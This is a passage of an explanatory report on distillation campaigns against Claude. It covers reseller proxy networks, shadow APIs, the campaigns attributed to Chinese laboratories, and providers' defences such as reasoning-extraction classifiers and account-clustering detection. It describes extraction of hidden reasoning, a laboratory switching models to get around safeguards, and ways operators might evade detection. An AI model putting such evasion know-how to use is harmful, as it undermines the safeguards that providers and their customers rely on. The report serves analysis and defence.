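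Readers outside the government have to take much of this on trust. The agencies say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns but, as SecureWorld points out, offer no direct evidence that it directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. Some dates also conflict. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the agencies themselves say R1 came out in early 2025. Their claims about what each company took should therefore be treated with caution. Their account of how the companies got access has more support, because Anthropic had described several of the routes from its own records.

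### Why a middleman makes bans and attribution harder

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic describes a proxy network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The network mixed requests meant to extract Claude's abilities with requests from unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Suppose a laboratory sends 200,000 requests a day through a network of this size, while ordinary customers send 800,000. If the network spreads them evenly, each account sends 50 requests a day, and 10 of those are from the laboratory. A programmer could easily send 50 in a day, and the other 40 are unrelated to the laboratory's. The provider can only spot the laboratory's requests by looking for similar prompts across many accounts. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the real network's traffic was extraction.

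If the provider finds and bans all 20,000 accounts, the ordinary customers lose access too, at least until the reseller replaces the accounts. The laboratory never had an account in its own name, so it can buy access from another reseller the same day. At the 2025 average of 26 cents for a US phone verification, new phone checks would cost the first reseller $5,200, plus whatever it pays for other checks such as payment cards. It can spread these costs over all its customers.

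A provider can ban accounts without knowing who the customers are, but it has to identify them to attribute the requests. A provider that links thousands of accounts has usually found the reseller, not the laboratory behind some of the requests. Anthropic says it traced campaigns to particular laboratories partly through request metadata, which the aggregators in the September advisory obscure. Industry partners who had seen the same activity on their own platforms also helped.

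Qian argues that Anthropic and the White House both misread the proxy economy by treating it as something a few Chinese laboratories designed for copying models. The criticism seems fair to the White House memorandum, at least to the quoted passage, which mentions proxy accounts only as a tool of the campaigns. It's less fair to Anthropic, which describes commercial services with unrelated customers. But Qian is right that the size of the ordinary market matters. If a few laboratories were the only buyers, banning their accounts would put the resellers out of business. Because thousands of other people pay for access, the resellers can survive without the laboratories and will still be there when they return.

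Stricter checks at sign-up haven't removed this demand. Qian reports that each new barrier, from phone numbers and credit cards to live face scans, has created a new business in evading it. Face scans have led to the harvesting of biometric data from ordinary people, often those who were already disadvantaged. A check that stops some resellers may therefore shift harm onto people who have never used the model.

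### What the buyers receive

Buyers of resold access can't see which model answers their requests. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether resellers supplied the models they advertised. They studied what they call *shadow APIs*. These services resell access to restricted models, including in regions where the provider doesn't offer it, without disclosing their source.

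The researchers first looked for these services in the released code of published AI papers. Of 92 projects that used a language model through an API, 21 sent requests to at least one shadow API. A wider search found 17 services in the code of 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Most of these papers' authors worked in places where access is restricted, such as China. Individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

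Researchers tested eight models on each of three popular resale services, or 24 combinations in all. They used a *fingerprinting* tool, which sends a model a set of questions, turns the answers into a list of numbers, and finds the known model whose stored fingerprint is the smallest distance from that list. In 11 of the 24 cases (45.83%), the closest match was not the model on sale. In three more, the tool picked the right model but the distance was unusually large.

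| Model that the buyer ordered | Model that the answers resembled | Number of services |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open model | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o, a larger model | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, a larger model | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, without the reasoning mode | 2 |
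| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B, a small open model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An older version of DeepSeek's model | 1 |

The results don't prove that resellers cheated in all 11 cases. In four of them, the buyer seems to have received a larger or newer model than the one ordered, which a cheating reseller would have little reason to supply. Fingerprinting also wrongly flagged an honest setup 3% of the time when the researchers tested it on six setups whose real models they knew. At that rate, 24 honest services would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so false alarms are unlikely to explain most of the mismatches. The researchers also chose the three services partly for their popularity, and they don't extend the result to the other 14.

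A matching fingerprint didn't guarantee good answers either. Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on multiple-choice questions from a medical licensing exam. The three resellers' versions averaged 36.95%, even though the fingerprinting tool identified all three as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish the cause.

A laboratory that buys resold GPT-5 answers to train a copy might instead get answers from a small model that it could have downloaded free. CyberInsider reports that the companies in the September advisory ran quality checks to catch providers altering their answers, which might also catch a dishonest reseller. Testing jailbreaks through a reseller can also mislead an attacker. Zhang and colleagues rated the harmfulness of answers to one published jailbreak at 0.90 on Google's own service and about 0.67 on the resold versions, so a test through a reseller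 would have understated how well the attack worked on Google's service.

### Stolen keys and fabricated accounts compared

Resellers can use stolen keys, accounts that they have created under false details, or genuine subscriptions that they share among customers.

| | Stolen key | Fabricated account | Shared subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the operator | Finding or buying the key | Passing the sign-up checks, plus any fee per query | A flat fee, divided among the users |
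| What ends its use | The owner or provider cancels the key | The provider bans the account | The provider bans or limits the account |
| Who bears the loss | The key's owner first, then the provider | The provider | The provider |
| What may give it away | A sudden change in one customer's use | Similarities between many accounts | More use than one person would normally make |

A stolen key saves an attacker the most money when queries are expensive. But the supply of stolen keys depends on other people's carelessness, so they are harder to replace than fake accounts.

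Neither kind of access has a fixed lifespan. Microsoft says the fraud using its customers' keys ran from July 26 to at least September 17, 2024, nearly eight weeks. Anthropic doesn't say how long accounts in the 20,000-account network lasted, but the network replaced them after each ban, so how long any one account lasted mattered less.

Providers also have to search for stolen keys and fabricated accounts differently. A stolen key belongs to a real customer with a history, so the provider can compare today's requests with last month's. A new fabricated account has no history, so the provider has to look for what it shares with other accounts, such as payment details or the timing of requests. Anthropic found accounts that shared both in one campaign it traced. The provider can ban a fabricated account, but banning the account behind a stolen key would punish the victim, so Microsoft replaced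 its customers' keys instead.

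## The campaigns to copy Claude disclosed in 2026

Anthropic attributes that campaign to the Chinese company DeepSeek. It was the smallest of three that Anthropic disclosed on February 23, 2026. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it accused seven Chinese companies, and the campaigns it attributed to five of them total about 190 million exchanges. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses.

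### What the three companies collected

MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges in the February disclosure. It sought to copy Claude's skill at coding and using software tools, which a model needs to work as an agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps). Anthropic found the campaign while MiniMax was still training the model the answers were meant for. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

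Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, collected over 3.4 million exchanges on a wider range of subjects, including data analysis, image recognition and agents that operate a computer. Later it also tried to get Claude's *hidden reasoning*, the steps a model writes out before its answer, which the provider keeps from users.

DeepSeek collected just over 150,000 exchanges with Claude. In some, it had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme or write politically safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted the safe versions to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects.

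### Alibaba, and the companies that forwarded their customers' requests

On June 10, Anthropic wrote to two US senators accusing a fourth company, Alibaba, of copying Claude. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*, the letter cited more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. Anthropic called the campaign the largest known attack of its kind against Anthropic.

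Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on September 10, attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, five times the earlier figure. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Its aim was to extract the hidden reasoning of two versions of Opus, Anthropic's line of large Claude models, and Anthropic says the results helped train three versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba also used Claude as a research assistant, for example to help build practice environments for training its own models. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

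The periods covered by the June and September figures overlap by about five weeks. If the June count was complete, Alibaba must have collected at least 122 million exchanges in the eight weeks after June 5, or about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day before. Anthropic doesn't say whether the campaign more than tripled its pace as the company was complaining to the Senate, or whether the company later found traffic it had missed.

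Moonshot, meanwhile, used its own customers' requests as prompts, according to Anthropic. It forwarded them to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. In one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through a reseller's network of 5,380 accounts. It saved at least some of the exchanges for training. These requests were a small part of the over 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot between May and July.

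Forwarding gives a company both better answers for its customers and realistic training data. The prompts look as ordinary as those in a reseller's logs, but the company can choose which ones to forward. Anthropic says DeepSeek picked out users who reached DeepSeek's models through coding tools such as Anthropic's own Claude Code, and forwarded some of their requests to Opus. Anthropic counted over 12.1 million exchanges from DeepSeek in 14 days of July, or about 860,000 a day. That daily average is nearly six times the total for the campaign disclosed in February.

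The customers seem not to have known that their requests were being forwarded to Claude. One user, whom Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese army, submitted surveillance-camera data about one person to what the user believed was Kimi. Another sent working credentials for a Russian government database to DeepSeek. Anthropic could read both, along with the names and email addresses of hundreds of other people. It admits that it doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers about the forwarding.

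Xiaomi, the phone maker, saved its users' conversations with its MiMo models and later submitted them to Claude. Anthropic counted over 400,000 exchanges through more than 1,500 accounts during 20 days in March and April. It suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of MiMo partly to gather conversations for this purpose, because most of the requests began as the trial was ending. The timing is consistent with that, but companies also commonly use free trials to launch products.

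Zhipu, which trades as Z.AI outside China, had over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude over 17 days in June and July. It used most of them to clean up training data it had already collected. Zhipu also tried to use Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, to give its own GLM models cybersecurity skills. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, so Zhipu's staff switched to another American company's model and used an older Opus model to grade the answers. Anthropic says the staff chose these two models because they judged the safeguards to be weaker.

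The last two companies in the report relied on middlemen. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up a resale service through a shell company. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, so Anthropic concludes that MiniMax built it to harvest conversations. If Anthropic is right about SenseTime, the trade in logs that Qian and Xinhua described has at least one buyer.

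### Exchanges per account

The number of exchanges per account shows roughly how heavily each operator used its accounts. The February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account. Alibaba averaged about 43,000 (151 million exchanges over 3,500 accounts), and Moonshot averaged about 56 forwarded requests per account.

The Alibaba figure is certainly too high, because it is three months of exchanges divided by the number of accounts in use at the peak. The first pool alone had nearly 5,000 accounts, so the average can't have been much above 30,000 exchanges per account. If the 25,000 accounts in the June letter also belonged to this campaign, the average falls to about 6,000.

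The February average is also misleading because use per account differed widely between the campaigns. Moonshot used only "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, so its accounts must have averaged at least 3,400 each. That leaves an average of fewer than 600 exchanges per account for DeepSeek and MiniMax combined.

Daily rates make for a fairer comparison where Anthropic gives a period. The table uses its rounded figures.

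| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, February | 16 million | 24,000 | Not given | 670 | Unknown |
| Alibaba, June letter | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 days | 1,150 | 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 day | 860 | 860 |
| Moonshot, forwarded requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | 56 | 6 |
| Zhipu, hidden reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | 2,800 | 280 |
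| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 days | 270 | 13 |

Six requests a day per account is what a casual user might send, so no sensible limit on individual accounts would have stopped Moonshot. Moonshot had a good reason to limit each account's traffic, because its customers were waiting for answers and a wave of bans would have interrupted the service. But the low figure may also result from how the requests were counted. The accounts belonged to a reseller, and if the reseller had other customers, 56 is only Moonshot's share of the requests each account sent.

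Alibaba used its accounts far more heavily on its busiest day. That would make sense if it expected to lose them and wanted as many answers as possible first. Still, 860 requests in a day don't prove abuse. Coding agents can send a request at every step of a task, so one busy programmer might send several hundred.

Accounts add little to the cost of either approach. In the earlier formula, C = P/Y + q, a 30-cent account that yields 56 answers adds about half a cent to the cost of each. One that yields 860 answers adds less than a twentieth of a cent, even if the provider bans it the same evening. An operator that wants to avoid notice can therefore afford to use many accounts and send few requests from each.

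### What a laboratory does with the answers

The simplest use is imitation. The laboratory takes its prompts x₁, x₂, … and Claude's answers y₁, y₂, … and adjusts the parameters θ of its own model to reduce

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that its model would give Claude's answer to that prompt. L falls as the model becomes more likely to write what Claude wrote. A language model produces text one token at a time, so an answer of 1,000 tokens supplies 1,000 small corrections. Hidden reasoning is especially useful here because it contains the intermediate steps. A model that sees only final answers has to work out for itself how to reach them.

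Imitation can work with few examples. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite* carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and produced 10,750 examples for further training of a Qwen model. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are about 30,000 times as many as the answers selected in that project. The number of exchanges is therefore a poor measure of what a company gained, unless we also know how many it kept.

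DeepSeek wanted Claude to grade answers, which helps a new model learn from its own mistakes. In this form of *reinforcement learning*, the new model writes several answers to the same problem, Claude scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Claude's scores are most useful for work with no answer key, such as judging whether an explanation is clear.

Reinforcement learning also requires tasks for the new model to practise on, and Anthropic says some campaigns aimed to generate tens of thousands of them. For example, Claude might write a broken program and tests that a repaired version must pass. The new model can then attempt the repair a thousand times, and the tests can score every attempt without another query to Claude. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because one expensive query can be used repeatedly. An exchange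 that produces a good task may be far more useful than one that produces a single answer to imitate.

Distillation doesn't give a laboratory Claude's parameters, or the data and methods that produced them. The formula for L covers only the prompts the laboratory collected, so on other prompts the new model has to rely on its earlier training. A weak model trained on excellent answers may learn their style without gaining the ability needed to produce them. Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

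Anthropic says that models trained to copy Claude don't inherit its safeguards. This is plausible, since a company that collects coding answers will collect few examples of Claude refusing a dangerous request. Anthropic also claims that copying Claude's reasoning can make a model more capable in biology or cyberattacks even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. That would be an important result, but Anthropic cites its own research for it and gives no figures.

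### How Anthropic identified the companies

Shared payment methods and coordinated timing linked DeepSeek's accounts to one another in the February case, but a reseller's accounts could look much the same. Anthropic attributes the accounts to DeepSeek based on request metadata, which it says led to specific researchers there.

Anthropic says the metadata in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff at the company. If so, the match would be hard to explain innocently, though it is stronger evidence of who was involved than of what the company had approved. To identify MiniMax, Anthropic used metadata and infrastructure indicators, and checked the timing of the traffic against the company's public product roadmap. Outsiders cannot repeat that comparison because Anthropic has not published the dates of the traffic.

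Anthropic has reasons to keep its logs private, since they contain customers' data and publishing the details that gave the campaigns away would show the next operator what to hide. But the same September report lists web domains and a network address for a dating-app scam so that other companies can check their own records, and it lists nothing comparable for the distillation campaigns.

The totals for each company are less certain than the existence of the campaigns. Some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it divided this traffic among the companies or what it counts as a distillation exchange. Zhipu's total, for example, consists mostly of requests to clean up data. Different counting rules could change the totals a great deal without changing which companies took part.

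The forwarding claims were easier for outsiders to test, at least while the forwarding was going on. A researcher could have sent questions to Kimi and compared the answers with Claude's, as Zhang and colleagues did with resold models. A reseller of Kimi, rather than Moonshot, could have swapped the models, but it would have had little reason to supply a more expensive one. SenseTime bought its transcripts from somebody else, and Anthropic may have learned of the purchases because SenseTime used Claude to write the software that processed them.

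The US government supports the accusations but adds little that readers can check. After the White House memorandum in April, a State Department cable named the same three companies that Anthropic had named in February, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. The September advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI names five of Anthropic's seven companies, omitting Xiaomi and SenseTime, and adds StepFun. Some of its material seems to come from the industry. It cites companies' disclosures about proxy networks, according to SecureWorld, and repeats the detail about MiniMax switching models within 24 hours. The agencies also say Moonshot took significant data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic's account of Moonshot, published two days later, doesn't mention Fable.

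The documents that Reuters reviewed are better independent evidence, because the Chinese researchers wrote them. In one paper, from April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training material for smaller Qwen models. Papers like this show that the practice is common and that Alibaba has engaged in it, but not that anyone used fake accounts or stolen cards.

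Anthropic also wants governments to act on its reports, which could give it a reason to exaggerate. In a February post, it argued that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China, and in a June letter it asked Congress to penalise the laboratories responsible. But it also admits that some attempts to get Claude's hidden reasoning succeeded, and that one company was collecting millions of answers a day. A company inventing a threat would probably not admit such embarrassing weaknesses. The broad account is therefore credible, but the exact totals deserve less trust.

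### Replies from the companies and from Beijing

The accused companies have said very little. *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that the three companies did not reply when asked for comment in February. Alibaba had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, when the paper published its article on the June letter, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article instead quotes Tian Feng, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

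Moonshot has come closest to a denial. In July it told China's National Business Daily that Kimi K3 owed its performance to original changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. But a company could make such changes and still train on Claude's answers. The statement also came before Anthropic's September report, so it doesn't address the forwarded requests.

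The Chinese government has said much more. Its embassy called the White House's accusation "pure slander" in April, PC Gamer reported. The foreign ministry described the US accusations as smears in September, according to Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The commerce ministry gave the fullest answer on September 9, which is translated in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. It said the accusation had no basis in fact or law, and that distillation is a neutral method used worldwide. It also called the providers' regional restrictions unfair terms and accused Washington of using its security agencies to protect private companies. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) also reports a threat of countermeasures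 if the United States acts against Chinese firms on these grounds.

The ministry's best argument is that American companies do the same thing. It says their own reports show that they distil Chinese models extensively. But the ministry also describes those models as open to companies everywhere, so American companies can distil them without false identities. The ministry's statement does not mention fake accounts or stolen payment cards, which are the most serious part of Anthropic's complaint.

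American companies have also trained on one another's models. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that when OpenAI announced it was withdrawing its models from the coding tool Cursor, it noted that Elon Musk had admitted in court to using OpenAI's output to train xAI's models.

Critics also see a double standard in how American AI companies train their own models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that artists, authors and media organisations are suing these companies for training on their work. Anthropic is a defendant in several such cases. Three music publishers have sued it twice, once for over $3 billion over more than 20,000 songs, and a fourth has filed its own claim. They say Anthropic copied lyrics without a licence, and Anthropic says this is legal as fair use. Claiming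 a right to train on other people's writing without permission makes it awkward for Anthropic to object when others train on Claude's output. But the publishers' complaint doesn't excuse false identities and stolen cards, which Anthropic could object to whatever the customer did with the answers.

### What governments have done about it

Distillation is not illegal in itself, as The Straits Times notes, and part of the American companies' complaint rests on their terms of use. At meetings in Chengdu in July, American officials warned Chinese regulators that collecting models' answers could in some cases amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side said it was open to acting in such cases but made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their own regulator where ordinary use ends and organised collection begins.

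On July 23, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the possible responses included sanctions and the Entity List, a US blacklist that restricts exports to the companies on it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese model company on the list over distillation. Congress was considering bills to keep Chinese models out of federal agencies and the Defense Department. The defense bill would also cover models that others had distilled from the Chinese ones. These bills would take some American customers away from Chinese companies, but they wouldn't stop anyone from collecting Claude's answers.

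### How much of China's progress comes from copying

The American agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development work. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers described it as only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and none offered a measurement of distillation's effect.

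The agencies also say that DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data it extracted, but they don't estimate that cost. At the price of 1 cent per answer used earlier, ten million answers would cost $100,000, which would hardly change the total, though long answers from a large model would cost more. The objection is stronger if it means that DeepSeek avoided the research spending behind the models it copied.

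Stronger safeguards offer a better test. If copying is central to these companies' work, the safeguards should slow them down, and there are signs that they have. The Business Times carried a Reuters report on November 26 that Z.AI was behind schedule on its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release that month. One source attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, and another said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot.

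Sources expect new American limits on Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres to cause further delays. But those limits took effect only on November 19, so they can't explain much of the time Z.AI had already lost. In the same week Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model, and claimed that a new design let it match models about three or four times its size. If that is true, the company can still make progress through its own engineering. The evidence so far fits the view that copying speeds these companies up considerably but doesn't account for everything they have achieved.

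Moonshot still seems to think answers from other companies' models are worth having. According to one of Reuters' sources, it turned to distilling models from Google and Meta as answers from Claude and OpenAI's models became harder to collect.

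## How AI providers detect and limit farmed accounts

Anthropic says in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) that new defences have cut the data that distillers harvest from Claude by around 90 to 99%, though it calls its evidence early. If the figure is right, an operator who farms accounts to copy Claude now gets far less data for the same effort.

Providers can check users' identities at sign-up, look for accounts that act together, cap how much each account uses, and change the model's output to make it less useful for training. Anthropic does all of these, but its October measures focus on protecting Claude's hidden reasoning.

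### Anthropic's October 2026 defences

The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic as calling transcripts of this reasoning "the most valuable kind of data" for distillers. Users aren't supposed to see the full transcripts, but a protected record of them may still pass through users' programs. A program that uses a model through an API usually resends the whole conversation with every request, and this can include the record, so that the model can continue from where it stopped. If customers can move the record elsewhere or edit the text around it, they get more chances to make a model reveal the record's contents.

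Anthropic has therefore restricted how the record can be used. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, API accounts opened since August 31 can't edit certain earlier parts of a conversation with Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Older models, which have weaker protections, can no longer read the records that newer models produce. With Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can use the record. This last rule makes farmed accounts less useful, because an operator can't collect reasoning through one organisation's account and work on it through another's.

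Anthropic also uses classifiers to spot requests that try to extract Claude's reasoning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) describes a two-stage system. Systems usually have two stages so that a check that needs little compute can cover all the traffic, while a slower, more careful one examines only the requests the first check flags. If the first check wrongly flags 2% of ordinary requests and the second wrongly confirms 4% of those, the system blocks 0.08% of ordinary requests.

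Anthropic says its system wrongly flags less than 0.1% of legitimate requests. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the company describing the system as "roughly as robust as those that prevent Claude from helping build bioweapons". Internal and external testers tried to get around the classifiers, and Anthropic fixed the gaps they found.

Accounts that keep attempting extraction face tighter usage limits and possible bans. Anthropic says it has closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, often less than two hours after a campaign began. Since September 24 it has also charged for some requests that it blocks before Claude answers, so failed extraction attempts can cost money too.

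### What the 90 to 99% figure measures

Radar Digital explains that Anthropic estimated how many reasoning tokens distillers were extracting on its platform and found 10 to 100 times fewer than before, a fall of 90 to 99%. The estimate doesn't cover the other material that distillers collect. Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests to get Claude's answers, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up training data. Neither needed hidden reasoning, so both kinds of campaign could in principle continue even if extracted reasoning tokens fell by 99%, although account bans would hinder them.

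The range is also wide. A laboratory that was getting the reasoning behind a million answers a day would get 100,000 after a 90% cut and 10,000 after a 99% cut. Even 10,000 could be useful, since the Shanghai Jiao Tong project described earlier used about 5,000 selected answers, but the loss would hurt a laboratory that needs millions of examples much more.

Anthropic can only count extraction that it recognises. Suppose it detected distillers taking 1,000 million reasoning tokens a month before the new defences and detects them taking 50 million a month now, a fall of 95%. If distillers are also getting 200 million a month through a new method that Anthropic can't detect, the real fall is 75%.

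According to Radar Digital, Anthropic admits that it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to defeat all the new protections, and that it doesn't know how long the results will last. KultureGeek points out that distillers may be using other providers instead, which would fit the Reuters report that Moonshot turned to models from Google and Meta.

Outsiders can check some of the claims. A developer can open a new API account and see whether the limits on editing work as described. Customers can count how many of their harmless requests the classifiers block. If a representative sample of 3,000 harmless requests produced no blocks, the false-positive rate would very probably be below 0.1%. Researchers could also buy access from resellers and track prices, as Thomas and colleagues did with Twitter accounts. But only Anthropic has the logs behind the 90 to 99% figure.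 An auditor would need them, along with Anthropic's rules for deciding which requests count as extraction.

OpenAI measured its defences with an internal test instead of an estimate from real traffic. In OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, automated attackers tried to recover reasoning that a model had produced for an earlier prompt, and adapted to the defences they met. On average, they succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. The model and the safeguards changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. A real laboratory might also think of attacks that OpenAI's software didn't try. Anthropic's figure reflects real distillers, but it includes those who gave up without trying very hard.

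### Identity checks at sign-up

In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify themselves before using certain advanced models through its API. Each organisation must provide a government-issued ID from a supported country, and one ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. In the earlier formula, where a check adds s/k to the cost of an account, this limit keeps k at one during that period. An operator who wants 500 verified organisations at once therefore needs about 500 IDs. By contrast, merchants could once verify several Google accounts with the same free internet phone number. Most new OpenAI users don't face the ID check because it applies only to those who request the covered models.

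In February 2026, Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said were the routes people most commonly exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Such programmes often offer free or discounted use, which makes them attractive to distillers.

A genuine ID only shows who opened the account, and someone with real documents can pass an identity check and then hand their access to someone else. StepFun reportedly pooled its own employees' accounts, and Anthropic says MiniMax used a shell company. Identity checks also don't stop someone from using a stolen API key, because the key's owner has already passed them.

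### How providers find accounts that act together

The best-known published method for finding coordinated accounts comes from work at Facebook. Cao, Yang and colleagues described it in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (2014) and named it SynchroTrap. They had noticed that accounts under one operator's control tend to do the same things at around the same time, and to keep doing so. An AI provider could adapt the method as follows:

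1. For each account, the provider records events such as sign-ins, payments and requests. Each event has a time and an item that other accounts might share, such as a network address or a payment card.
2. The provider compares accounts in pairs. Two events match if they involve the same item and happen within a set period, such as ten minutes.
3. The provider scores each pair of accounts, A and B, by how much their events overlap: J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. This is the number of matching events divided by the total number of events, counting each match once.
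4. The accounts become points in a graph, and the provider draws a link between any two whose score is above a threshold.
5. Software picks out clusters, which are groups of accounts joined by these links, and reviewers examine the large or tightly connected ones.

If two accounts each have ten events and eight of them match, they have 12 events between them, counting each match once, so their score is 8/12, or 0.67. Two strangers using the same café's wifi at the same time might have one match in ten, which gives a score of 1/19, or 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 would link the first pair but not the second.

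Ten million accounts form about 50 trillion pairs, too many to compare one by one. The provider can avoid most of this work by comparing only accounts that share at least one item, such as a payment card or network address. It can also give more weight to rare items, because three accounts that pay with the same card probably have one owner, while thousands of unrelated students may share a university's network address.

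Facebook used SynchroTrap on its own site and on Instagram, and uncovered more than two million malicious accounts and 1,156 large campaigns in one month. It later combined this kind of evidence with machine learning. *Deep Entity Classification* (2021), by Xu, Goossen and colleagues, describes a system that judges an account partly by the accounts around it, including friends of friends. The system reduced abusive accounts on Facebook by an estimated 27% beyond what existing methods caught. An AI provider has less evidence of how accounts are connected, because its customers don't befriend one another. It has to link accounts by payments, network addresses, timing and the wording of prompts.

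Anthropic used this kind of evidence to find DeepSeek's accounts. It says the accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns, which it interprets as *load balancing*, or spreading work across accounts to keep each one's share manageable. Such patterns can reveal a shared operator because unrelated customers rarely send such similar amounts of traffic at such similar times. The prompts provided more evidence. Anthropic has seen variations of one request for careful data analysis, which would look harmless on its own, arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

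Operators can break the links between accounts by giving each one its own card, address and schedule. This costs money and slows collection, so a detection system can be useful even against operators who know how it works.

### Why most flags on single accounts would be wrong

When fraud is rare, even an accurate detector can flag more honest accounts than fraudulent ones. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 5,000 are fraudulent. Its detector flags 99% of the fraudulent accounts (4,950) and only 0.1% of the honest ones (9,995). About two-thirds of the flagged accounts belong to honest customers.

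Evidence from groups can remove most of these errors. Suppose the provider has used payment and network data to sort its accounts into groups of 20, and all the fraudulent accounts fall into groups of their own. It now acts only when the detector flags at least three accounts in the same group. If false alarms strike honest accounts independently, the chance of three or more in a group of 20 is

C(20, 3) × 0.001³ × 0.999¹⁷ ≈ 0.0000011

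plus a tiny amount for four or more. There are about 500,000 honest groups, so on average the provider would wrongly act against about half a group, or 11 accounts. It would still catch practically every fraudulent group, because the detector flags nearly all of their members.

| | Acting on single accounts | Acting on groups with three or more flags |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent accounts caught | 4,950 | About 5,000 |
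| Honest accounts wrongly flagged | 9,995 | About 11 |
| Share of flagged accounts that are fraudulent | 33% | Over 99% |

False alarms tend to occur in groups because people who share a network often do similar work. If a detector wrongly flags one student's machine-learning experiment as distillation, it may also flag the experiments of the other 19 people in the laboratory. A reseller's accounts can also carry mostly ordinary requests, which makes them harder to flag. A provider should therefore have people review a cluster of accounts before banning all of them.

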